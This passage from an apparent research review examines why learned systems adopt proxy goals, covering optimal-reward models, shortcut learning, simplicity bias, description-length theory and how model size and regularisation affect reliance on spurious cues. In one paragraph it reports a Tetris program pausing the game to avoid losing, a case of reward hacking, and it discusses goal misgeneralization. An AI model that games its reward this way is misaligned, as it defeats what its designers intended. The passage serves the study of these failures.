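Rayo and Robson also conclude that the strength of a desire is not a good measure of its contribution to fitness. They give the example of a hiker crossing Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. They argue that inherited information about large animals with fangs is precise compared with what the hiker can find out, and that there are few good reasons to approach one. There are often good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave more to the hiker's judgement. This anecdote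 does not test the theory.

These proxies can fail when circumstances change. Rayo and Robson mention contraception, and the fall in birth rates as incomes rose, as signs that people will give up expected offspring for other things they value.

A limit on how finely people can distinguish between utilities could also separate their goals from fitness. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of pleasure and that people make mistakes when two options feel almost equally good. People then choose better if their utility rises steeply over the outcomes they are most likely to choose between. That range of outcomes shifts after each major decision, so the best design adjusts people's utilities afterwards without letting them anticipate the change. Someone moving to California might therefore overestimate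 how much happier they will be there.

These models show which desires selection would favour under certain assumptions, but not that human desires evolved for these reasons. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) argues that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

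### Does gradient descent search over goals?

In all these cases, a designer or natural selection compares agents with different goals and keeps those that do best. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as two nested loops, an inner one in which an agent learns to maximise its reward and an outer one in which evolution changes the reward. Ordinary training of a neural network has only one loop, which adjusts the policy directly. The optimal reward results apply to such training only if the network contains something like an internal reward and a process that pursues it, and if training can change that reward.

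Gradient methods can improve an internal reward when a programmer provides one. Sorg developed an algorithm that adjusts the weights of an agent's internal reward during its lifetime, in the direction that should increase the designer's reward. In several environments, including versions of the worm task, the resulting agents did better than agents that used the designer's reward directly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups this algorithm with later methods that learn internal rewards for neural networks. But in these methods the programmer decides in advance which part of the agent is the reward, and it is an open question whether gradient descent would create such a part by itself.

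Changing the goal might not be the easiest way to compensate for a limit. In the hidden-food experiment, the best internal reward raised the bird's score to 0.0745, but remembering where it had looked would have raised the score to 0.1153. A training process that could provide either would therefore improve the score more by providing the memory. Sorg and colleagues make a similar point in theory, that the more freely a designer can improve the rest of the agent, the less there is to gain from changing its reward.

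Their experiments do not measure how much of the gain would remain, because they mostly compare agents whose other settings are fixed. Some evidence suggests that changing the goal can still help. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues scored each reward using the best of a range of learning and exploration rates, and the best internal reward still beat the designer's. In a task where a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line, Sorg and colleagues found that a reward for height often helped more than further adjusting how finely the agent represented its situation. But both searches covered only a few settings, whereas gradient descent can change every weight in a network.

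This also weakens the analogy with evolution, which has to work through genomes. In the closer analogy that Carlsmith suggests in *Scheming AIs*, evolution selects whole brains directly, so it might be able to correct a mistaken belief as easily as add a taste for food. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument for the taste would then be much weaker. A network that uses the same weights in many situations may still make errors that it can't correct in one situation without causing errors in others. Samuelson and Swinkels's model would then give a reason to expect some compensating bias, but the bias could be in the network's estimates instead of its goal.

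The small-sample argument applies best to a network that learns within each episode. Such a network might receive only a few rewards before the episode ends, while training draws on millions of episodes. It could then do better with a built-in preference for things that usually lead to reward than by learning their value anew in each episode. If the network does not learn within an episode, all the learning happens in training, where there is no such shortage of experience.

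Working examples therefore support the pre-computation argument that training can save an agent work by giving it a goal that is easier to act on, but only where something searches over goals while other limits stay fixed. These examples show that a proxy can be the best goal for a limited agent, but not how often gradient descent finds such a proxy.

Researchers still deliberately search for internal rewards. *MLREF* (2026) uses language models to design rewards and defines the problem much as the 2010 work did. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolutionary search to set how the balance between internal and task rewards changes during training.

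*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests how well the results of such a search transfer. For agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it searched over rewards built from four generic drives. The resulting reward helped on the tasks used in the search, and on one new task it beat both the task reward alone and a standard novelty bonus. But adding a reset action that was unavailable during the search made learning collapse, and the agents did worse than those with no internal reward.

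## Which of several predictive cues does a neural network learn to use?

Ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't compare goals one by one, so whether a network ends up with a proxy depends on which patterns it learns from its data. Researchers have studied this most closely in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. A classifier doesn't pursue anything, so extending the findings from cues to goals is an inference. But a classifier has much the same problem as the orchard agent, because several cues may predict the right answer in training and some of them will stop working elsewhere.

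### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places, because it had learned to use position. It could also have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules fitted the training data, so the data did not show which one the researchers intended.

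Developers usually test a network on examples held back at random from the training data. This exposes a network that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that uses a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the held-back examples too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

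Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks take shortcuts because shortcuts are easier to learn. How easy a cue is to learn depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have sorted the stars and moons by position. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

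### Networks that ignored half of each image

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how completely a network can ignore a useful cue. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit zero with photographs of cars, and the other paired the digit one with photographs of trucks. A standard network could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

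The researchers trained four kinds of network on the combined images, and all four classified them perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the images then had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the experiment with ten classes. When the digits and photographs no longer matched, the network's answers agreed with the digit about 99% of the time.

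Ignoring the photographs did not lower these networks' training accuracy, because the digits predicted the class perfectly. Shah and colleagues therefore also tried a simple cue that separated the classes with a single threshold but was right only 95% of the time. The other cues were always right, but each needed six thresholds. The networks' accuracy on new data was about 95%, and it fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and made no errors.

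The networks' accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they had memorised many of the exceptions. This would help explain why training did not correct the networks. Once a network has memorised the cases where its shortcut fails, learning a better rule can do little to improve its training accuracy.

The neglect of the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR depends partly on how the networks are trained. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on MNIST-CIFAR with a modified method that worked in rounds. The middle layers of networks from later rounds carried much more information about the photographs than those of networks from early rounds.

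### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. In the orchard, colour has a predictivity of 90% and is highly available, while smell and firmness together have a predictivity of 100% but are less available.

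To vary the two separately, the researchers generated data with two hidden quantities, each of which predicted the label to a chosen degree. They made one quantity more available by giving it a larger range in the input. They then compared each network with the statistically best classifier, because when two cues are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use both. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured a cue that was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and networks without nonlinear units had little. (Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts is a wider question, since depth is only one aspect of size.)

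The same thing happened with images. Each image contained a circle and a square, one larger than the other, whose colours both predicted the label. An image network called ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, the same type of network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, made the network better at recognising the birds.

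Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for how the two properties combine in a wide network with one hidden layer. If a cue's average values in the two classes are μ and −μ, in units of its spread, and the input multiplies the cue by a, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's signal in the input is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. But the derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

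### What makes a cue simple

People often explain these results by saying that networks prefer simple cues, but they define "simple" differently. Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier would need to use it. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several other definitions, under which a cue may count as simple if it varies slowly across inputs, if a small network can learn it, if a linear probe can read it off an untrained network, or if a short computer program can calculate it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that even "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. Researchers have therefore relied on artificial datasets like MNIST-CIFAR, where the features are easier to identify.

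Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. The basic finding has some support outside such constructions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classified textures using a few low-frequency cues, which vary gradually across the image, although a large number of high-frequency cues predicted the labels better.

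Availability avoids the dispute over definitions but risks being circular. If "available" only means that networks tend to use the cue, availability can't explain why they use it. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity by controlling something measurable, such as the size of a shape. For cues that nobody designed, we need a way to measure availability before seeing which cue the network learns to use.

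### The price of a rule and the price of its mistakes

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers such a measure and a theory of when a network should switch from one cue to another. Suppose you want to send someone the correct labels for N examples that they can already see. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, then the information needed to correct its predictions. A simple rule is short but leaves a lot to correct. The theory treats a network as if it chose the rule that makes the whole message shortest.

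If a rule p gives the correct label y a probability of p(y|x), an efficient code needs −log₂ p(y|x) bits for that label. This is also the network's cross-entropy loss, measured in bits. The expected length of the message is therefore

L(p) + N × E[−log₂ p(y|x)],

where L(p) is the length of the rule. Some of the cost of the labels may be unavoidable, because even the best possible prediction can leave uncertainty. This part is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect the choice. What remains is

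L(p) + N × D(p),

where D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with the best possible prediction. (It is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's.) The first term is fixed and the second grows with the amount of data, so longer rules become worthwhile as data accumulates. If the proxy is shorter but more wasteful than the intended rule, the learner should switch at

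N* = (L_intended − L_proxy) / (D_proxy − D_intended).

Suppose the proxy is 1,000 bits shorter than the intended rule but wastes 0.1 bits per example, while the intended rule wastes nothing. The proxy gives the shorter message until N* = 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 examples, after which the intended rule does. If the proxy wastes nothing in training, N* is infinite, and more of the same data will not make the learner drop the proxy.

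In the orchard example, suppose the rule for ripeness is perfect but 1,000 bits longer than the rule for colour. If the colour rule is wrong a fraction e of the time, encoding its errors takes an extra H(e) bits per fruit.

| How often colour matches ripeness | Bits wasted per fruit | Fruits before the switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.469 | about 2,100 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 12,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 88,000 |
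| Always | 0 | never |

The proxy would last forever with the training data in the last row, but with the data in the second row it loses out after about 12,400 fruits.

This calculation may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a cue that was 95% accurate even when they had enough data to learn a perfect one. The simple cue carried no information about the label in a tenth of the examples, so relying on it wasted an average of 0.1 bits per example. Suppose, for illustration, that the simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and the complex one takes 1,100. Guessing wastes a full bit per example, so if only the complex cue is available, it is worth learning after 1,100 examples. If the simple cue is also available, the complex rule is 1,000 bits longer and saves only 0.1 bits per example, so it is worth learning only after 10,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the learner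 would use the complex cue only if the simple one were missing. Nobody has tested this explanation on Shah and colleagues' data.

### Too little data, and too much

More data doesn't always bring the learner closer to the intended rule. Marty and colleagues describe two opposite regimes. If the intended rule is longer than the proxy but more accurate in training, as in the orchard, the learner adopts it only after seeing enough data. But an even longer rule may be more accurate still because it uses peculiarities of the places where the data came from. The learner will then abandon the intended rule once it has enough data to justify the longer one. When both kinds of alternative exist, the learner adopts the intended rule only if the amount of data falls between these two thresholds.

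An experiment with images of coloured digits tested both regimes. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. High digits were red and low digits green in the first environment, and the colours were reversed in the second.

To test the first regime, the researchers put a quarter of the images in one environment and three quarters in the other. Colour then gave the right answer 75% of the time if the network ignored the environment, while the digit's shape always gave the right answer. The network should rely on colour when data is scarce and on shape when it is plentiful.

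In the second regime, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Flipping 15% of the labels limited the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. Each image also had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use colour to predict every label. Relying on shape instead wastes H(0.15) ≈ 0.61 bits per image. If the watermark rule were 10,000 bits longer than the shape rule, a network should switch from shape to the watermark after about 16,400 images.

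The researchers estimated the actual lengths with a method called prequential coding, which measures how much data a network needs to learn a cue:

1. Shuffle all the other cues, so that only one tells the network anything about the label.
2. Train a new network on a small number of examples and measure its loss on the next batch.
3. Add that batch to the training data, train another network from scratch, and repeat with larger and larger batches.
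4. Add up how far the loss on each new example was above its final level. The total is the estimated length of the rule.

For example, if the loss is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 900 and zero after that, the rule's length is 100 + 450 = 550 bits.

They then trained ordinary networks on all the cues together, using datasets of many sizes. They shuffled each cue in the test images to see how much accuracy the network lost, and recorded the dataset size at which the most important cue changed. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switch points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape sooner when colour was less reliable, and kept using shape for longer when there were more watermark patterns.

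These results strongly support the theory, but in a very small setting. The networks had only two hidden layers and the images were 32 pixels wide, because estimating the lengths meant training a new network from scratch for every dataset size. The theory also covers only rules that use entirely separate cues, whereas real networks switched gradually from one cue to the other and seemed to use some of both near the switch. Marty and colleagues say that realistic tasks, where many cues are partly predictive and interact, may have no single dominant cue.

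Their measure of length also limits what the theory explains. A cue counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The theory can predict how two cues compete from how quickly a network learns each alone, but it doesn't explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape. For the same reason, the lengths depend on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data can make complex rules easier to learn. That fits the earlier point that an agent built on a language model might refer to ripeness as easily as to redness.

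### When noise makes the simpler rule better

A network may also learn a simple rule because its inputs are unreliable. Suppose the earlier rule holds, so that a fruit is ripe if it smells sweet or feels firm, but not both, and each sensor is independently wrong 10% of the time. The correct rule then gives the right answer only when both sensors are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Colour is right 90% of the time, so it is the better guide in training, however much data there is. If engineers later repair the sensors, an agent that still goes by colour will not benefit.

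In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with strings of bits. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained networks on the noisy strings to see whether the networks would learn the rule that works on clean strings. They compared Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads its input one step at a time.

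Sensitivity is one measure of how simple a rule is, with lower values meaning simpler rules. It is the sum, over all the input bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the answer. A rule that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 0, and one that copies a single bit has a sensitivity of 1. The parity of four bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are ones, has a sensitivity of 4 because every flip changes the answer. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that Transformers favour low-sensitivity rules more than LSTMs do.

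Transformers performed well despite noise when the rule was the parity of a few bits or the majority vote of an odd number of bits. On the majority tasks, with modest noise, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. But these rules are unusual because the true rule is also the best way to predict the label from noisy bits. When Peters and colleagues tried 3,200 random rules that depended on a few bits, the Transformers mostly failed to learn the true rule, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. The best rule for noisy data usually had lower sensitivity than the true one.

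In those cases the Transformers may just have been learning the rule that scored best. To isolate the effect of simplicity bias, Peters and colleagues used noisy data on which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate. The Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. When the researchers changed the loss to favour sensitive rules, Transformers could learn the true one, but only if the strength of this pressure was in a narrow range. The LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised their training data. The researchers note that the effects needed fairly high levels of noise, which natural data may not have.

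### When more data slows learning

The description-length theory is based on the number of examples, but training also takes computation. Paren builds on Peters and colleagues' work by varying both the amount of data and the number of training steps. It also compares Transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. Each label was the parity of half of d bits, and the network had to discover which half. Increasing d makes the cue less available.

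With 10,000 training steps, the MLP learned longer parities as it got more data. It learned 16-bit parities with 8,000 examples and 22-bit parities with 80,000. The Transformer also learned 16-bit parities with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. With fresh examples at every step, it could not learn parities of more than 10 bits. The table below shows its accuracy at 18 bits, where guessing would give 50%. The scaled budget increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, so the network saw each example about 320 times.

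| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Scaled budget: training | Scaled budget: test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

(The two budgets are the same for 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row is presumably chance variation between runs.)

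The training accuracies show that the Transformer failed in two different ways. With 2,400 examples and the fixed budget, it memorised the data and did little better than chance on new strings. With 80,000, the budget ran out before it had learned to fit the training data. The scaled budget solved the problem at 18 bits, but some of the slowdown remained at 22 bits, where the Transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples and only 77.1% with 240,000, despite taking ten times as many steps.

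There are 48,620 ways to choose 9 bits out of 18, so naming the right ones takes only about 16 bits. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so a program that checked them all could find the answer from a few dozen examples. The Transformer could not find it from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. It failed because computation during training was limited, and adding more data made the failure worse. Prequential coding would count this rule as long for the Transformer, despite its short specification, because each label would take nearly a full bit to encode until the network found the pattern.

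Paren also tested what happens when easier cues are present. In one experiment, five weak cues were each right 60% of the time and one strong cue was always right. If the weak cues' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, so a network gains a lot by learning the strong cue. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the Transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong cue once it was 10 bits or longer. When the weak cues were only 2 bits long, the networks could still learn a strong cue of up to 12 bits. Training on fresh data at every step helped the MLP throughout but often made the Transformer worse.

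An easier test paired a cue that was right 85% of the time with another whose reliability and length varied. The Transformer had a scaled budget in this test. Both types of network learned to use the better cue in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. The description-length theory predicts this result when computation isn't the main constraint.

Across the single-cue experiments, Transformers tolerated unreliable cues better than MLPs did, while MLPs were better at learning long cues. The comparison isn't clean, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings. Paren suggests that more varied data may make it harder for the Transformer's attention mechanism to pick out the relevant bits, but has not tested this.

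### Why a shortcut can outlast training

If networks merely learned shortcuts first, longer training might be enough to remove their influence. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that it often isn't. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a very wide network, one can break the output down into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, that training learns independently. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in each pattern after time t is proportional to

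e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, training removes 99.3% of its error in the time it takes to remove 39% of the other's.

Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, on data that falls into clusters. Most waterbirds in the training photographs might be in front of water, for instance, with a small cluster in front of land. They prove that patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. In the simplest case, where the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, they also calculate how much weight the network gives to each cluster's pattern once training is complete:

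w = π / (σ² + π).

Here π is the fraction of the data in the cluster, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose the main cluster in each class contains 45% of the data and the exceptional one 5%. If σ² is 0.1, their weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the common pattern dominates. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. The shortcut's lasting influence therefore depends on variation within the clusters as well as their sizes.

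Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no bias towards available cues, but they assumed that examples within a class hardly vary. Lim and colleagues find that the effect of cluster size disappears under that assumption, which helps to reconcile their result with the theorem. The two papers also differ in that Hermann and colleagues make a cue stronger in every input, while Lim and colleagues make it match the label in more examples.

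Another explanation for shortcuts is that cross-entropy loss pushes a network to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can keep its influence even when the loss penalises wide margins, so this can't be the only cause. They also tested ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and celebrities, and found that the shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. However, they identified the shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so the experiment shows that what this network learned had high availability by their measure, but not that someone could have used the measure to predict the shortcut in advance.

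### From cues to goals

Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea of a shortcut to agents, but their main example, a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing, is reward hacking, because the signal failed to penalise pausing. The star-and-moon network is closer to goal misgeneralization, since its labels were correct. But experiments on classifiers can't show whether an agent that relied on the same cue would use it as evidence or pursue it as a goal. Maze experiments can test more directly which cues guide what agents pursue.

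A classifier also gets the correct label for every example, whatever answer it gives, while an agent usually gets feedback only on the actions it takes. If the red-eater never bites green fruit, it gets feedback on only half of the fruit it meets, so by the theory's arithmetic it should have to meet twice as many fruits before it switches to ripeness.

An agent that relies on one cue might never switch to a better one. Suppose every red fruit is ripe and a tenth of the green fruit is too. A classifier would be penalized for its mistakes about green fruit and could eventually learn the better rule. An agent that ate only red fruit would find all of it ripe and have no evidence that it was missing ripe green fruit. It would have to bite green fruit, perhaps by occasionally acting at random, often enough to learn what the ripe ones have in common.

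## Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

In experiments with networks of different sizes, adding parameters sometimes weakens a shortcut, often changes little, and occasionally strengthens it. Larger networks would take fewer shortcuts if networks took them only because they were too small to learn anything better. The MNIST-CIFAR networks also count against that explanation, because they ignored the photographs even though such networks can classify them well without the digits.

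### Why counting parameters is not enough

People usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its effective capacity is the complexity of the rule it actually learns, which can be far less than its parameters would allow. A large network may learn only a simple rule, or none, because training stops too soon, as with the Transformers that didn't learn long parities in 10,000 steps. The training data may also contain too few examples that contradict the simple rule, or the network's designers may use regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the network can fit the data.

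The order of the data can matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how well texture predicted the label early in training. Networks that first saw very reliable texture cues often failed later, when texture and label disagreed. Making texture less reliable early on reduced these failures, but further training on shortcut-heavy data could quickly bring them back.

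Design choices also limit what a network learns. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared a forecasting model that read a series of measurements one at a time with a version that read them in blocks of 16. The version that read blocks was much worse at predicting fast fluctuations. No one could have predicted this from the two versions' parameter counts alone.

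### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

The best-known evidence that size can do harm comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which used two sets of photographs. In CelebA, the network has to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and gender is a shortcut because very few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, it has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is a shortcut. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and recorded the error rate in the group where the network did worst.

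Under ordinary training, this worst-group error was high at every model size. The researchers therefore reweighted the loss so that each of the four groups had equal influence regardless of its size. On CelebA, the narrowest network then had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example had errors of more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%. The large models still made fewer mistakes on average.

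A small network can't memorise the exceptions to a shortcut one by one. If training weights those exceptions heavily, the network can reduce its loss only by finding a rule that also works for them. A large network can memorise them and keep the shortcut for everything else. Reweighting then has little effect, because there are no training errors left to weight. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a linear classifier that can fit all its data reaches the same solution with or without the weights.

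A large network could learn the intended rule and memorise its exceptions, but Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the solution that needs less memorising. Suppose colour matches ripeness for 9,000 of the 10,000 fruits a network learns from. A colour rule then leaves 1,000 exceptions. The intended rule, based on smell and firmness, leaves 2,000 if those cues are noisy enough to be wrong for one fruit in five, so the colour rule needs less memorising. Now suppose we remove most of the fruit whose colour matches their ripeness, leaving 500 each of ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green. The colour rule still leaves 1,000 exceptions, but the intended rule leaves only 400.

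Simulations and a proof support this account. In the simulations, larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group once the four groups were equal in size or the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. The researchers also proved a version of the account for a linear classifier with extra noise inputs that it can use to memorise examples. If the shortcut is precise enough and fails for at most one example in 2,001, a classifier with enough noise inputs will very probably get at least two-thirds of some group wrong. Under similar conditions, a classifier with no noise inputs and plenty of data gets less than a quarter of any group wrong.

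The same reasoning suggests discarding examples until the groups are equal in size. When the researchers did this, they kept only 3.4% of the CelebA data, but a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on everything. The two networks had about the same average error. With balanced data, larger networks did better than smaller ones. However, both reweighting and this remedy require someone to know what the shortcut is and label it in every training example.

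### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Designers often don't know which shortcuts their data contain. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore studied ordinary training, varying the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT. Making a network larger did not worsen its performance on the worst group in any of these experiments, and it sometimes helped if the network had been pretrained on other data. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained versions of BERT also did better at judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a task where negation is a shortcut.

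Among networks that started from random weights, larger ones did no better than smaller ones. On CelebA, size made little difference even with pretraining. These findings are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that size hurt only when they reweighted the groups. Pretraining may matter because it makes complex rules easier to learn, as Marty and colleagues suggest, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

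LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of size also depends on how designers balance the classes, for example blond and non-blond. Balancing requires the class labels but no knowledge of the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, increasing network size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12% when the networks fitted all their training data, and by up to 40% when they did not. With no balancing, or an unsuitable kind, increasing size made no difference or reduced accuracy on the worst group. When the researchers repeated Pham and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments with balanced classes, size helped much more than in the original experiments.

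Which way of balancing the classes does harm depends on the dataset. Waterbirds contains over three times as many land birds as water birds. Removing land birds to balance the classes also removes many of the few pictured over water, the examples that count against the shortcut. In CelebA, the rare examples are in the smaller class, so removing non-blond people leaves them in place. Showing the network blond people more often works less well, because it sees the same few blond men repeatedly. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as this training went on, probably because the network memorised those men. Stopping early seemed to prevent much of the collapse, so in this case a tighter limit on training time helped against the shortcut.

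*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found on four standard benchmarks that balancing the data can matter as much as using more sophisticated methods. It also questioned the usual advice to "just collect more data".

### How regularisation can bring a shortcut in

In a simple enough model, we can calculate how much a shortcut matters. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, do this for linear regression. Each input has a core feature x, which determines the label g apart from some noise, and a spurious feature y, which is correlated with x but has no effect of its own on the label. To measure reliance on y, they pair it with the core feature x̃ of an unrelated example and calculate

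C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g),

where f is the model's output and g is the label of the example that supplied y. In the orchard, this would mean showing the model the colour of one fruit with the smell and firmness of another. If its answers tend to follow the ripeness of the fruit that supplied the colour, C is positive.

The model minimises its average squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. Without the penalty, and with more examples than inputs, C is zero on average over the noise in the labels. The model does not systematically rely on the spurious feature, because the core feature already explains everything in the labels except the noise.

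A penalty changes this because spreading the weight over two correlated features adds less to the sum of squares than putting it all on one. Suppose x and y are each +1 or −1 and agree nine times in ten, as ripeness and colour do. Their correlation is then 0.8. With unlimited data, the reliance is

C = 0.64λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64).

| Penalty λ | Weight on ripeness | Weight on colour | Reliance C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
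| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

C is highest when λ is 0.6. It then falls because a large penalty shrinks all the model's outputs, not because the model goes back to relying on ripeness. The weight on colour keeps growing as a fraction of the weight on ripeness, from about a sixth at λ = 0.1 to over three-quarters at λ = 10. For a classifier that uses only the sign of the output, the relative weights would be a better measure than C.

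Real data is limited and noisy, so some penalty usually improves predictions. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this creates a trade-off between lowering test loss and avoiding the shortcut. If the parts of the core feature are uncorrelated and equally variable, and there are enough examples for each input, the λ that gives the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes λ on test data that resembles the training data will therefore get a model that relies to some extent on the shortcut. This is reasonable as long as new data also resembles the training data, because colour helps to predict ripeness there.

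Bombari and Mondelli next ask what happens when the model has far more parameters than examples. They analyse a random-features model, which passes the inputs through p random nonlinear units and trains only the weights on the units' outputs. If p grows fast enough compared with the number of examples, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs, they prove that the model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

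λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p))λ.

Here 2d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples, and μ̃²/μ₁² measures how nonlinear the units are. So this very large model can only learn roughly what a linear model can. Even when λ is zero, the first term remains, and the model behaves as though its weights were penalised. That term doesn't contain p, so adding parameters doesn't reduce it, but adding data does.

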